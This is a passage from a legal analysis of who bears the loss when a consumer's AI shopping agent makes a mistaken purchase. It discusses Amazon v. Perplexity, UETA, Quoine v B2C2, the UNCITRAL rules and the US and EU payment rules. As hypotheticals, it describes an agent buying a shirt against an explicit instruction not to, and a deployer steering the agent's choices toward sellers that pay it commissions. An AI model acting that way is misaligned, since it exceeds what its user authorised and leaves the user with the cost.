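Like the neighbour below the cold house, the publishers were third parties, and the court did not need agency law to connect Google with what the software wrote. But the ruling is only a preliminary order to stop repeating false statements, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach. German courts can make such an order without finding fault, but compensation usually requires fault. Google said it would appeal, and the ruling was not final in June 2026, according to *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (2026). The ruling also leaves open what happens when the software acts on a user's instruction, since the company can then say that the user did it.

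### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

Perplexity made that argument in an American appeals court and won. Its browser, Comet, runs on the user's computer and includes an AI agent called the Assistant. When a user tells the Assistant to shop on Amazon, it takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon.

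Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute, both of which concern access to a computer without permission. According to JOLT Digest, the trial judge who granted the March 2026 injunction reasoned that shoppers could let the Assistant into their accounts, but Amazon could still keep Perplexity out of its store.

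On August 4, 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, lifted the injunction. The court began by asking who was accessing Amazon's computers, a question that comes before whether the access was permitted. Amazon argued that it was Perplexity, because Perplexity's servers directed the Assistant's actions. Perplexity compared the Assistant to the browser feature that fills in a saved address, according to the law firm ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026).

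The judges agreed with Perplexity. Its servers never communicated directly with Amazon's, so the company had not entered Amazon's system itself. It had not entered through the Assistant either, because the federal anti-hacking statute applies to "whoever" gains access, which means a person. The judges wrote that however advanced the Assistant is, "it is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They concluded that the user had accessed Amazon with the tool's help. They also noted that the statute carries criminal penalties, and that Amazon's reading could have exposed ordinary shoppers to prosecution.

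This is effectively the Restatement's view of programs, and a deployer facing a claim over the Oregon ticket will surely cite the decision to argue that if the user accessed the airline's website, the user also bought the ticket. But the judges wrote that they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" and were not deciding whether Perplexity could avoid liability for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, "including tort claims". They were also only predicting, at an early stage of the case, that Amazon would probably lose on these two statutes.

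Even under those statutes, the outcome could depend on the product's design. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a company might count as accessing a website if it exercised more control over its AI agent or if its servers contacted the site directly. OpenAI's Operator, for instance, ran its browser on OpenAI's computers. It would be odd for the browser's location to decide who pays for a mistaken purchase, since the user types the same sentence either way and probably doesn't know where the browser is running.

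The ruling also moved some of the legal risk onto users. In a footnote, the judges said that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service with customers. Eric Goldman, a law professor commenting on McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against users. Amazon has since started to rely on those terms. After the Ninth Circuit refused in September to change its ruling, Amazon blocked Meta's AI agent, Muse, with a notice that unauthorised AI agents violate conditions "to which our customers have agreed". *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the notice and reports that Amazon also filed an amended complaint against Perplexity.

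Amazon argued in its request for a rehearing that website owners are "best positioned" to guard against AI agents' rogue actions and unintended consequences, according to MLex (2026), a legal news service. A user disputing a mistaken purchase could use that argument against the seller.

### When the deployer also earns from sellers

All of this assumes that the AI agent is trying to serve the user. But a deployer may take commissions from sellers, which gives it a reason to prefer one ticket over another.

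A human legal agent can't take a secret commission from the other side. An agent who does must hand the commission to the principal, compensate them for any loss and perhaps forfeit their own fee. Principals can consent to the arrangement if they know the important facts, but Cheong and colleagues point out that users of dominant digital platforms routinely consent to terms they have no real power to negotiate. Some professions have stricter rules. California, for instance, prohibits licensed talent agencies from splitting fees with the employers who hire their clients. No comparable statute covers most of the work that AI agents do.

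Suppose the airline flying to Oregon pays the deployer for each booking. If the deployer is the user's legal agent and kept the payment secret, the user can claim the payment without proving that it caused the mistake. The law generally treats a principal as knowing what its legal agent knows about the matter in hand. So if the deployer is instead the airline's legal agent and had the Maine invitation, the airline would be treated as knowing that the user didn't want the Oregon ticket, and would struggle to hold the user to it. If the deployer merely supplied a tool, neither rule applies.

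A commission doesn't by itself make the deployer the airline's legal agent. That depends on whom the deployer agreed to act for and who controls the deployer. The clearest case is when the seller provides the AI agent. Cheong and colleagues give the example of a traveller who asks Alaska Airlines' own AI agent for a flight under $300. However helpful the software is, the traveller is at best a third party dealing with the airline, so the airline would be responsible for a misreading, much as in *Moffatt*.

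When the deployer is independent, the user may never learn that a conflict of interest influenced the AI agent's choice. The ticket is the same whether the agent picked Oregon for a commission or by mistake, and only the deployer's internal records could show which.

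## Contract statutes: whether the deal binds

When an AI agent buys the wrong ticket, the user owes the fare if the contract with the airline is binding. If the user can cancel because of the mistake, the airline must return the $620 and try to resell the seat.

The main American statute on this is the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), usually called UETA. It is a model text that becomes law when a state legislature enacts it, and the Future of Privacy Forum reports that 49 of the 50 states have. UETA applies when both sides have agreed to deal electronically, which a court can infer if one runs a booking website and the other uses it. UETA is meant to stop courts from rejecting contracts merely for being electronic, and it leaves most of contract law unchanged. Its rules on mistakes can move a loss between the buyer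 and the seller, but they don't make the deployer or the model developer pay.

### How a program makes a contract

UETA defines an electronic agent as a program that starts an action or responds to one "without review or action by an individual". An airline's booking system is an electronic agent, since no employee reviews each order. A user's AI agent is one too if it buys without asking the user. If the user approves the order with a fingerprint, as in ChatGPT Wallet, the purchase is much more clearly the user's own act.

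Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew what the agents were doing. A person and an electronic agent can also form one. The fact that no human decided to buy the Oregon ticket therefore doesn't by itself release the user from the contract. According to the section's official comments, the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine.

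Under Section 9, an electronic record, such as an order, is attributable to a person if it was that person's act. The comments include acts of the person's electronic agent, for example when a company computer automatically orders goods in response to inventory data. They call such a program a tool, and the person who uses a tool is generally responsible for the results.

A wedding guest who types one sentence can predict much less than the company in that example, which chose the conditions for each order and so could have predicted them all. The drafters wrote in 1999 that programs might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and that courts could then interpret the definition accordingly. But they didn't indicate whether a program's autonomy should make its user less responsible.

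Section 9 doesn't settle whether a consumer's AI agent is the consumer's tool or the deployer's. According to the comments, a record belongs to the person "operating or programing the machine" and not to the machine. A company ordering its own stock may well do both, but a consumer only gives the instruction, and the deployer does most of the programming. An airline will argue that the agent is the user's tool because the user's name and card are on the booking, and will cite the Ninth Circuit's Perplexity ruling.

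Even if the booking is the user's act, its legal effect under section 9 depends on the circumstances and on other law. A party could therefore still argue about authority or invoke the rules on mistake.

Congress passed the Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act (E-SIGN) in 2000. Commentators often cite it alongside UETA (for example, in The Fashion Law's *Agentic AI Is Reshaping Commerce. Is the Law Ready?*). Like UETA, E-SIGN prevents a court from rejecting a contract solely because electronic agents formed it, as long as the law attributes their actions to the person who would be bound. But it has no test for attribution and no rule on mistakes, so it adds little in the Portland case.

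### Cancelling a mistaken order

Section 10(2) of UETA lets an individual cancel an order that resulted from their own error. The drafters were thinking of slips such as typing 1,000 instead of 100. Two people can often correct a slip like this before anyone acts on it, but an automated seller may ship the goods immediately.

The conditions are easiest to follow in an example without an AI agent. Suppose the wedding guest visits the airline's website herself and clicks the wrong Portland.

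She meets the first two conditions because she is an individual who made an error while dealing with another person's electronic agent, the airline's booking system. Section 10(2) isn't limited to consumers, so the self-employed bookkeeper should be able to use it for a business purchase, though a company could not.

The third condition, that the airline's system gave her no opportunity to prevent or correct the error, will defeat most claims. According to the comments, a confirmation screen is enough of an opportunity, as is a message that the buyer must accept before the sale goes through. An airline that shows the route before taking payment has probably provided one.

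(Airline customers often have a better remedy. Federal rules require airlines either to hold a fare for 24 hours without payment or to allow free cancellation for 24 hours, if the customer books at least a week before departure. A guest who notices the mistake that evening may not need UETA at all.)

If the website gave her no such opportunity, the guest must promptly tell the airline about the error once she learns of it, and say that she didn't intend to be bound by the order. Receiving a confirmation email she hasn't read doesn't count as learning of the error. She must then take reasonable steps to return what she received, following the airline's reasonable instructions. For an electronic ticket, this presumably means cancelling the booking.

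She must also have taken no benefit from the purchase. Flying to Oregon would end her right to cancel, and using airline credit from the ticket probably would too. According to the comments, a buyer can't cancel if what she received has changed in value before she can return it, because she can no longer restore the seller's position. An airline could argue that a seat loses value as departure approaches. Mere access to information counts as a benefit, so someone who buys the wrong market report and opens it has probably lost the right to cancel.

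Finally, the seller can't remove the right by contract. A clause stating that all sales are final has no effect on section 10(2). Maine's version of the section, *Effect of change or error*, has the same rule.

Airlines may be able to avoid section 10(2), because the federal Airline Deregulation Act stops states from imposing their own rules on airline prices, routes and services. Customers can still sue over promises the airline made. In *Northwest v. Ginsberg* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the Act blocked a frequent flyer's claim based on a state-law duty of good faith that the parties could not contract out of. An airline, unlike a grocery shop, could argue that the Act also blocks section 10(2), because the parties cannot waive that rule either.

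### Whether the software's mistake is the user's error

If the AI agent makes the booking, the airline's best argument is that section 10(2) covers only an error "made by the individual". The comments limit it to human error and call an error by an electronic agent a "system error", which falls under other rules. They also give an example very close to the Portland case, in which a buyer orders 100 widgets but the buyer's own computer system alters the order to 1,000. The drafters call this a "change", not an "error", and section 10(2) covers only errors.

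The user can reply that the airline's position is inconsistent. The airline treats the AI agent as the user's tool when charging the fare, but treats the agent's mistake as someone else's when the user tries to cancel. If section 9 makes the purchase the user's act, the mistake in it should be the user's too, just as a typo is still the typist's error when a sticky key contributed to it.

The user could also point to their own error in leaving out the word "Maine", but section 10(2) requires an error made in dealing with the other side's electronic agent, and the user was instructing an AI agent of their own choosing. The user could try to argue that this AI agent is the deployer's, and therefore "another person's", but that wouldn't recover the fare. The right is to cancel an order the other person received, and the airline, not the deployer, received this one.

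The argument is much stronger when the seller provides the AI agent. If a traveller types the same sentence into an airline's own booking assistant, the omission is a human error made in dealing with the seller's software, as section 10(2) requires.

The wording favors the airline when the AI agent is independent. Oddly, this can leave a careful user with a weaker claim than someone who mistyped an order on a website with no confirmation step. Fowler, the columnist whose AI agent bought eggs, had told it only to look for prices. He made no error in that instruction, so section 10(2) does not help him unless a court treats the software's error as his.

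### Who has to see the confirmation screen

Suppose a court accepts that the AI agent's mistake counts as the user's. The airline's website displayed "Chicago to Portland, OR". The agent read the page and clicked "Buy", but the user never saw the page.

The airline would say that it provided an opportunity to correct the error. Section 10(2) doesn't specify who must see the screen, and a seller often can't tell whether a person or a program is reading it. The section is meant to encourage sellers to build safeguards, which the airline did.

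The user would rely on the comments, which describe a confirmation screen shown "to the individual" so that he or she can stop the mistaken order. If only software reads the page, no individual can do that. On this reading, sellers who accept orders from AI agents would need some way to reach the user, perhaps through a message that the user must answer.

It is hard for the user to win on both points. To show an error "made by the individual", the user has to argue that the AI agent's acts are the user's own. But then the user also looked at the confirmation page when the AI agent did. The user could avoid this inconsistency by arguing that the human error was leaving out the word "Maine", but that again raises the question of whose electronic agent the user was dealing with. An airline with a clear confirmation page should usually win.

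If the user approves the purchase in a wallet, the first problem disappears, because approving the wrong city is a human error. The user had a chance to catch the mistake if the screen showed "Portland, OR", but not if it showed only "Portland". In the second case, the airline may have sent the full route to the AI agent, and the deployer's software may have shortened it. Section 10(2) concerns what the seller's system provided, so the user could lose the right to cancel because the deployer designed the screen badly.

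A less familiar rule, section 10(1), may become more useful. It applies when both sides have agreed to use a security procedure for detecting errors. If only one side follows the procedure, and the other would have caught the error by following it too, the side that followed it can cancel. The rule covers mistakes by machines as well as people. The Future of Privacy Forum lists several technical protocols that companies are developing for purchases by AI agents. Suppose the airline received, through one of these protocols, a statement approved by the user that the destination was Portland, Maine, and had agreed to check bookings against it. If the airline failed to check, the user could cancel without any argument about whose error it was. But the airline would have to agree to the procedure first, and the parties can vary section 10(1) by contract.

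### What the ordinary law of mistake adds

If neither rule applies, section 10(3) leaves the dispute to the parties' contract and to other law, including the law of mistake. American courts often follow the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, another American Law Institute summary, which UETA also draws on. Under it, when only one party was mistaken, that party can cancel if the mistake concerned a basic assumption behind the contract, the mistake made the exchange materially worse for them, and they did not bear the risk of it. In addition, either enforcing the contract must be unconscionable (grossly unfair), or the other side must have caused the mistake or had reason to know of it.

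The destination of a flight is a basic assumption, and a ticket to the wrong side of the country is a bad exchange. The claim probably fails on the last requirement, because nothing about the booking looks wrong to the airline and a court is unlikely to find a $620 loss unconscionable. The airline can also argue that the user bore the risk. Under the Restatement, people bear the risk of a mistake if they know their knowledge is limited but treat it as sufficient. A user who lets an AI agent buy a ticket without looking at it fits that description.

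In the English case *Raffles v. Wichelhaus* (1864), the parties agreed on a sale of cotton arriving from Bombay on a ship called the *Peerless*. Two ships of that name were sailing from Bombay, one in October and one in December, and each party said it had meant a different one. The buyer did not have to pay, which lawyers usually explain by saying there was no agreement to enforce. The confusion over the two Portlands also involved a shared name, but it was between the user and the AI agent. The airline offered a flight to a specific airport, and the AI agent accepted it.

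The law of mistake is more useful when the other party can see the error. If an AI agent offers $4,000 for a used bicycle listed at $400, a human seller will realise something has gone wrong and can't simply keep the money. When the seller is also using software, there may be nobody to notice the error at the time of the sale.

### Whose knowledge counts when nobody was watching

The Singapore Court of Appeal dealt with this problem in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it using software that needed little human involvement. Maxime Boonen, a director of B2C2, had designed almost all of the software. It calculated its prices from other orders on the exchange, so Boonen set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency, for times when there were too few orders. The market rate at the time of the dispute was about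 0.04 bitcoin.

In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update the program that brought in prices from other exchanges. The exchange ran short of orders. Quoine's system then calculated that two customers who had borrowed from Quoine might not be able to repay, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's fallback price. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

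Quoine argued that the customers had bought by mistake. To succeed, it had to show that B2C2 knew or should have known of the mistake, but nobody at B2C2 was aware of the trades when they happened. Four of the five judges looked instead at what Boonen knew. The software was deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output, so they could trace its behaviour to his decisions. They asked whether he had known, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept the fallback price, and whether he had set it to take advantage of such a person. They also considered anything he learned between writing the program and the trades.

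The judges found that Boonen had set the price mainly to keep the software running and protect his firm if something unexpected happened. B2C2 therefore won on the contract claim. The majority also held that the customers' mistake did not void the contract, because it was about how the exchange would work rather than about a term of the contract.

Jonathan Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. The answer seemed obvious to him, since Boonen had emailed Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," Mance wrote. He didn't think Quoine's carelessness should decide the matter. He noted an American rule, from a 1977 New York case, that a mistaken party's negligence doesn't bar relief if the other side hasn't materially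 changed its position and no third party's rights are involved. A user who complains to the airline within minutes could rely on that rule in a court that accepts it.

*Quoine* doesn't bind American courts, but they will face the same problem. The majority's approach suits an airline's conventional booking system because people wrote the system's rules. Unless they designed it to exploit confused customers, the airline has no guilty knowledge. That approach is much harder to apply to a language model, because nobody wrote a rule for when a user types "Portland". The trial judge in *Quoine* acknowledged that the law would have to develop for computers that could be said to have minds of their own.

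The user who wrote one sentence is the closest thing to a programmer of this particular purchase, because the developer's engineers didn't know about the wedding and the deployer wrote only general instructions. If the user's state of mind counts, it proves there was a mistake, since the user wanted to go to Maine, but it doesn't show that the airline knew about the mistake.

Some scholars would go further and say there was no contract. *Agentic commerce*, by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, quotes L. H. Scholz's argument that vague instructions to an algorithm don't show enough intention to support a contractual promise. This argument would release the user from the ticket purchase, but it's difficult to reconcile with section 14 of UETA. It also gives too little weight to what the seller saw. Contract law generally judges intention by how it reasonably appears to the other party, and the airline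 received a precise order for a particular flight.

Mance's test might not help the user either, because it depends on how much the imagined reasonable person knows. That person could recognize a price 250 times too high as a mistake without knowing anything else, but would need to have read the user's messages to see that a flight to Oregon was wrong. It would be harsh to judge the airline by information it never had.

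### The United Nations texts

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) has written two sets of rules on the same problems. Its 2005 convention on electronic communications in international contracts recognises contracts made by automated systems. Under article 14, which resembles section 10(2) of UETA, a person who makes an input error while dealing with the other side's automated system, and gets no chance to correct it, can withdraw the mistaken part of the message. The convention excludes purchases for personal, family or household use, so it would not cover the wedding ticket, even on an international flight.

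The Model Law on Automated Contracting, which UNCITRAL adopted in July 2024, is more relevant to AI agents because it expressly covers non-deterministic systems. Like UETA, it has no force until a legislature enacts it. Under article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for attributing a system's actions. If they haven't, an action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". An unexpected outcome does not by itself change this.

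According to UNCITRAL's official guide (2025), article 7 attributes an action to the person with the strongest link to it. Relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action. In the Portland case, the deployer had some control, but the user asked for the flight and would have taken it, so the action is still more likely to be attributed to the user. The guide adds that the Model Law doesn't affect any claim the user may have against the company that provides the system.

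Article 8, which is optional for countries adopting the Model Law, prevents the other party from relying on a system's action only if the person responsible for the system could not reasonably have expected the action and the other party knew, or should have known, that this person didn't expect it. Unlike section 10(2) of UETA, article 8 clearly covers the software's own mistakes, and it applies whether or not the seller offered a chance to correct them. However, the parties can agree to exclude it.

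The Oregon ticket probably fails both tests, because confusing the two Portlands is a foreseeable mistake and the airline had no sign of it. The $4,000 offer for a $400 bicycle would have a much better chance of passing.

UNCITRAL also considered a rule on whose state of mind counts when software makes a contract. One suggestion was to look at the system's design and the circumstances in which someone deployed it. According to the guide, the drafters left the question to judges, partly because national contract laws differ so much.

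### Attempts to update the rules

In the United States, there is little sign that anyone is revising UETA, so for now courts will have to apply its 1999 wording. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafted it, set up seven new committees in early 2026 on subjects such as forged property deeds, pet ownership after divorce and payment fraud. None concerns contracts made by software (*New ULC Study and Drafting Committees (Feb 2026)*). The only committee named for artificial intelligence in the commission's list of *Study Committees* deals with its use by state governments. The commission also approved four acts at its annual meeting in July, and none of them concerns electronic contracting (Stradley Ronon, *Uniform Law Commission Approves Four New Acts at Annual Meeting*, 2026).

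Europe is more active. In August 2025, the European Commission was weighing several options, including adopting UNCITRAL's model law or publishing voluntary contract terms (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission seeks to address legal uncertainty of AI-driven automated contracts*). The Commission expected an external study in 2026 to guide its next steps.

The European Law Institute, an independent body that proposes legal reforms, is working with UNCITRAL on terms that businesses could put in their contracts without waiting for legislation. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), a working draft from May 2026, offers three definitions of an "unexpected outcome". The first covers actions outside the limits or purposes set in the parties' contract, the second covers actions the parties could not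 reasonably have expected, and the third covers actions that depart from the settings or objectives the system's user chose.

If these terms applied to the Portland ticket, the choice of definition could decide the case. Under the first definition, the Oregon ticket would be an expected outcome if the contract allowed AI agents to book any flight. Under the second, the outcome would be arguable, because people often confuse the two cities. Under the third, the ticket would be unexpected because the user's objective was to get to a wedding in Maine, at least if the sentence the user typed was enough to set that objective. But the draft is for contracts between businesses, and the institute's governing bodies have not approved it. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner note that a consumer version would have to account for the law on unfair terms.

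In 2025, the European Law Institute adopted a separate set of model rules for consumers, the *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts*. They cover contracts made through an AI assistant and, unlike UETA, also cover the assistant's design, the contract under which the consumer gets it, and its supplier's liability to third parties. Consumers cannot rely on rules of this kind until a legislature adopts them, but a legislature that did so could deal with the airline and the deployer in the same statute.

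## Payment law: whether the money comes back

A user may get the $620 back through a bank even if the contract with the airline is binding. Under payment statutes, the refund depends on whether the account holder authorized the payment, and the bank must prove that they did. These statutes don't cover the neighbour's ceiling or the bookkeeper's photographs, because no payment caused those losses.

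In the United States, the rules depend on the type of card. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E cover debit cards, which take money straight from a bank account. The Truth in Lending Act and Regulation Z cover credit card purchases, which are loans until the user pays the bill. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, is responsible for both regulations.

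Regulation E protects only accounts held mainly for personal or household purposes. State law governs commercial payment orders, according to *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a June 2026 alert from the law firm Goodwin. If the bank followed an agreed security procedure in good faith, such an order generally binds the customer even when it was unauthorized. A bookkeeper whose AI agent sends money from a business account therefore has less protection than the wedding guest.

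### Paying by debit card

Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the consumer started it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it. A human assistant who knew the wedding was in Maine would have had no actual authority to buy a ticket to Oregon, so the payment for the ticket seems to be unauthorized.

But there is an exception if the consumer gave someone an "access device", meaning a card, a code or another way into the account. The regulation's official comments give the example of a family member or co-worker who has permission to use the card and exceeds it. The consumer is liable for everything that person spends. This is reasonable when someone lends a card to a brother, since the bank can't know what they agreed. It is harsher on someone who typed a card number into an AI agent's settings because the settings page asked for one.

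If the exception applies, the user recovers nothing from the bank under this rule, even if the instruction was as clear as "Portland, Maine, not Oregon". The exception is meant for cases where someone acting for the user exceeds their authority.

The exception ends when the consumer notifies the bank that transfers by that person are no longer authorized. Deleting the card from the app may stop the AI agent in practice, but it doesn't count as notice to the bank. Notice protects only against later transfers, so it would help a user whose AI agent kept buying tickets, but not one who discovered the problem when the first ticket arrived.

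Lawyers who advise the industry disagree about how firmly these rules apply to software. Goodwin says the law between users and their banks is "largely settled" against the user. Lande (2026), in *New Reg E Liability*, also writes for banks, but leaves the question open and warns that banks may have to pay for AI agents' mistakes. Goodwin's reading seems right for a user who knowingly handed over a card number. The user could object that a program isn't a "person" who can receive an access device, but this would probably backfire, because if the AI agent is only the user's tool, the user started the transfer and it wasn't unauthorized.

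The user has a better argument if the AI agent reached the money without being given access to it. If Operator had paid for Fowler's eggs with a debit card, he could have argued that he had given it access to a shop but not to his bank account. Receiving the eggs would still have weakened his claim, because they look very much like a benefit. A ticket to the wrong side of the country is less clearly a benefit.

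The exception also does not apply if someone obtained the access device through fraud or robbery, because the official comments treat the resulting transfer as unauthorized. This rule would cover a fake shopping assistant that collects card numbers to steal from their owners, but not a genuine one that confuses two cities.

If the transfer does count as unauthorized, the law limits the loss of a consumer who reports it in time. After the loss or theft of a card or code, a consumer who tells the bank within two business days of learning about it loses at most $50, and one who takes longer loses at most $500. If nothing was lost or stolen, the consumer owes nothing for transfers reported within 60 days of the bank sending the statement. If the consumer misses that 60-day deadline, liability for later transfers has no limit. The bank can't make consumers bear more of the loss because they were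 careless. The wedding guest would therefore recover between $120 and the full $620 by reporting in time, or nothing if the exception applies because the guest handed over the credentials.

Lande points out that Regulation E also lists "an incorrect electronic fund transfer" as a separate kind of error. To claim this error, the user doesn't have to show a lack of authority. The obvious cases are a bank that sends $6,200 instead of $620, or pays the wrong company. In the Portland case, the bank paid the airline the amount it asked for. The user would have to argue that a transfer is incorrect whenever it differs from what the consumer wanted, but a bank that never saw the instruction could hardly have checked for a difference.

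A claim can still be worth making, since the bank must investigate, normally within 10 business days. It can take up to 90 days for a debit card purchase, but usually only if it puts the money back in the account in the meantime. It can take the money out again if it finds no error.

### Paying by credit card

Regulation Z limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use to $50. For an online purchase made with only the card number, the cardholder usually owes nothing, because the card company gave the seller no way to identify the person using it.

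The definition of unauthorized use is narrower than the one for debit cards, though, because it excludes use by anyone with actual, implied or apparent authority. A user who stores a card with an AI agent has arguably given it apparent authority to buy things. The official comments repeat the example of the family member or co-worker, and again the cardholder must pay unless the cardholder has told the card company that the person may no longer use the card. The user probably recovers nothing by this route either.

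Credit card users have a second way to recover their money that debit card users lack. Under Regulation Z, a "billing error" includes a charge for goods or services that the consumer, or someone the consumer designated, did not accept, or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. The user must dispute the charge in writing within 60 days of the first statement that shows it. The card company then has two billing cycles, and no more than 90 days, to resolve the dispute. Meanwhile the user can withhold the disputed amount, whereas a debit card user has already paid and is asking for the money back.

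The Oregon ticket is a weak case for "not delivered as agreed", because the airline agreed to fly someone to Oregon and is ready to do it. "Not accepted" is more promising, because a user who opens the confirmation email and rejects the ticket within minutes can say they never accepted it. The airline will reply that the AI agent was the user's designee and accepted the ticket at checkout, or that nobody can reject exactly what they ordered. State law determines what counts as acceptance, so the outcome could vary by state. Goodwin thinks this rule makes it easier for consumers to back out of an AI agent's purchase, and expects some to use it when they simply regret buying something.

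A cardholder can also raise against the card company most of the claims and defences they have against the seller. A user who has a right to cancel the contract can therefore enforce that right without suing the airline. The user must first try to settle the matter with the seller, and the purchase must exceed $50. It must also normally have taken place in the user's home state or within 100 miles of their address, though where an online purchase takes place is open to argument. The rule covers only what the user still owes on the purchase, so it is best to raise the claim before paying the bill.

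### Chargebacks

Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard have their own refund procedure, called a chargeback. The user complains to the bank that issued the card. If the complaint fits one of the network's categories, that bank takes the money back from the seller's bank, which takes it from the seller. The seller can contest this with evidence, and the network can make the final decision.

Card network rules go beyond the statutes. The networks promise cardholders zero liability for unauthorized transactions on both debit and credit cards, and allow disputes about goods that never arrived or didn't match their description. According to *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, the trade group for American retail banks, the networks added these protections to encourage card use.

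None of the categories fits a flight to the wrong Portland. The zero-liability promise covers unauthorized payments, so whether it applies depends on the dispute about authority. The airline described the flight correctly and will supply it, so the user can't complain on either of those grounds. A complaint about a cancelled booking fails if the airline clearly disclosed that the ticket was non-refundable. The bank might give the user the benefit of the doubt, but the user can't count on it.

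If the user wins the dispute, the airline usually pays. It loses the fare, typically owes a fee, and has to resell the seat. Sellers with too many chargebacks can also face penalties or lose the ability to take cards. Goodwin notes that large sellers can pass this risk to the AI agent's provider by contract, but small ones mostly lack the bargaining power. A small shop could therefore pay for a mistake that the deployer was much better placed to prevent.

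A chargeback also doesn't settle whether the user owed the fare. If the contract is binding, the airline can still demand payment, although few airlines would sue over $620. The airline is more likely to close the user's account.

### What a signed record can prove

Because so much depends on authority, companies are trying to produce better evidence of it. The original design of Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses digitally signed records called mandates. An intent mandate records the user's request in words, along with limits such as a list of permitted sellers or a requirement that the purchase be refundable. A cart mandate records the exact items and price, and the user signs it if they are present to approve the purchase. A payment mandate shows the bank and the card network that an AI agent was involved and whether the user was present. The signatures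 make later changes to these records detectable.

Signed records would settle some disputes quickly. If the user signed a cart that listed "Chicago to Portland, OR", they can't plausibly deny approving it. If the user signed a request for Portland, Maine, and the cart was for Oregon, the AI agent made the mistake.

Even that much can be hard to show without linked records. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), a commentary by the researcher Aashis Luitel, imagines a user who tells an AI agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The shop's record shows an order from the user's account, the payment service's shows a charge, and the AI company's shows the instruction not to buy. All three may be accurate, but none connects the charge to the task. The shop received a valid login token, which the user may have approved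 weeks earlier, but the limit on this task stayed in the AI company's systems. Luitel proposes that the AI company turn each request into limits that other companies can enforce, and that the user approve those limits before the agent starts work.

That would stop the shirt purchase, but it wouldn't settle a dispute over "Book me a cheap flight to Portland for the wedding." Everyone can agree on what the user typed, what the AI agent bought and when, and still disagree about who should pay when the instruction has two readings. A signature on the instruction doesn't resolve that. Translating the instruction into limits doesn't either, because the translation may use the wrong reading. If the software converts "Portland" into the airport code PDX, and the user approves the code without knowing that it means Oregon, the user has signed the mistake. Yan's results on approval prompts also suggest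 that a signature isn't strong evidence that anyone read the details.

Under American law, a user may be unable to recover money from the bank even with records that prove beyond doubt that the AI agent disobeyed a clear instruction. If the user gave the agent a debit card, Regulation E's exception still applies, and the bank owes nothing. The records would help the user much more in a claim against the deployer, but they might also help the deployer if they show that the user approved the purchase anyway.

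Goodwin reports that Visa now requires companies offering payments by AI agents to register, verify the user's instruction, enforce limits that match it and keep detailed records. Following these rules protects a company from fines from Visa, but not from a customer's claim that the AI agent exceeded its authority.

### The American Express promise

In April 2026 American Express announced Agent Purchase Protection, an offer to cover mistakes that the statutes leave the user to pay for. American Express' *The next generation of commerce* sets out the terms, under which the company will provide the cover "in the future".

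American Express's promise applies to its US credit cards and covers purchases that differ from the purchase intent the cardholder approved. The AI agent must be registered with American Express and use its software kit, and American Express must have received the approved intent. The cardholder first has to start a return with the seller, where that is possible. American Express would then cover the full price and other reasonable charges that the mistake directly caused, which might include some of the extra cost of a late ticket to Maine.

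This cover goes well beyond Regulation Z, because it applies whether or not the AI agent had apparent authority. But American Express warns that it may reject claims where the intent is "subjective or non-verifiable", and gives "best" and "really nice" as examples. It could easily treat "cheap" the same way. The Oregon ticket clearly deviates from an approved intent of "Portland, Maine", but if the intent was only "Portland", American Express could say that the AI agent bought what the cardholder approved. The cover is for software that disobeys a precise instruction, whereas ordinary people tend to lose money through imprecise ones. American Express can also change the terms at any time.

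Apetrei (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders* that ChatGPT Wallet is the first product built on the company's kit. Users confirm each purchase, so someone who overlooks "OR" on the screen may have lost the claim by approving the purchase.

### The European and British rule

Under the European Union's second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorized only if the payer consented to it in the way agreed with the bank. The bank must normally refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day. If someone misused a lost, stolen or misappropriated card, the payer may have to bear up to €50 of the loss, or up to £35 under the matching British regulations.

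Europe has no direct equivalent of the American exception for a furnished access device. But payers must take reasonable steps to protect their security credentials, and those who fail to do so through gross negligence can lose the whole amount. A bank could argue that giving a password to an unapproved AI agent was grossly negligent. That argument is harder to make when millions of people do the same, following the deployer's instructions.

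The EU's payment services directive requires two forms of identification for most online payments, such as a phone and a fingerprint, tied to a particular amount and payee. If the bank didn't require this when it should have, the payer generally bears no loss unless they acted fraudulently. Under the directive, a bank's record that a card was used is also not necessarily enough to prove that the payer authorized the payment. So if an AI agent buys a ticket with stored payment details and without the user's approval, a European bank may have to bear a loss that an American bank could pass to its customer.

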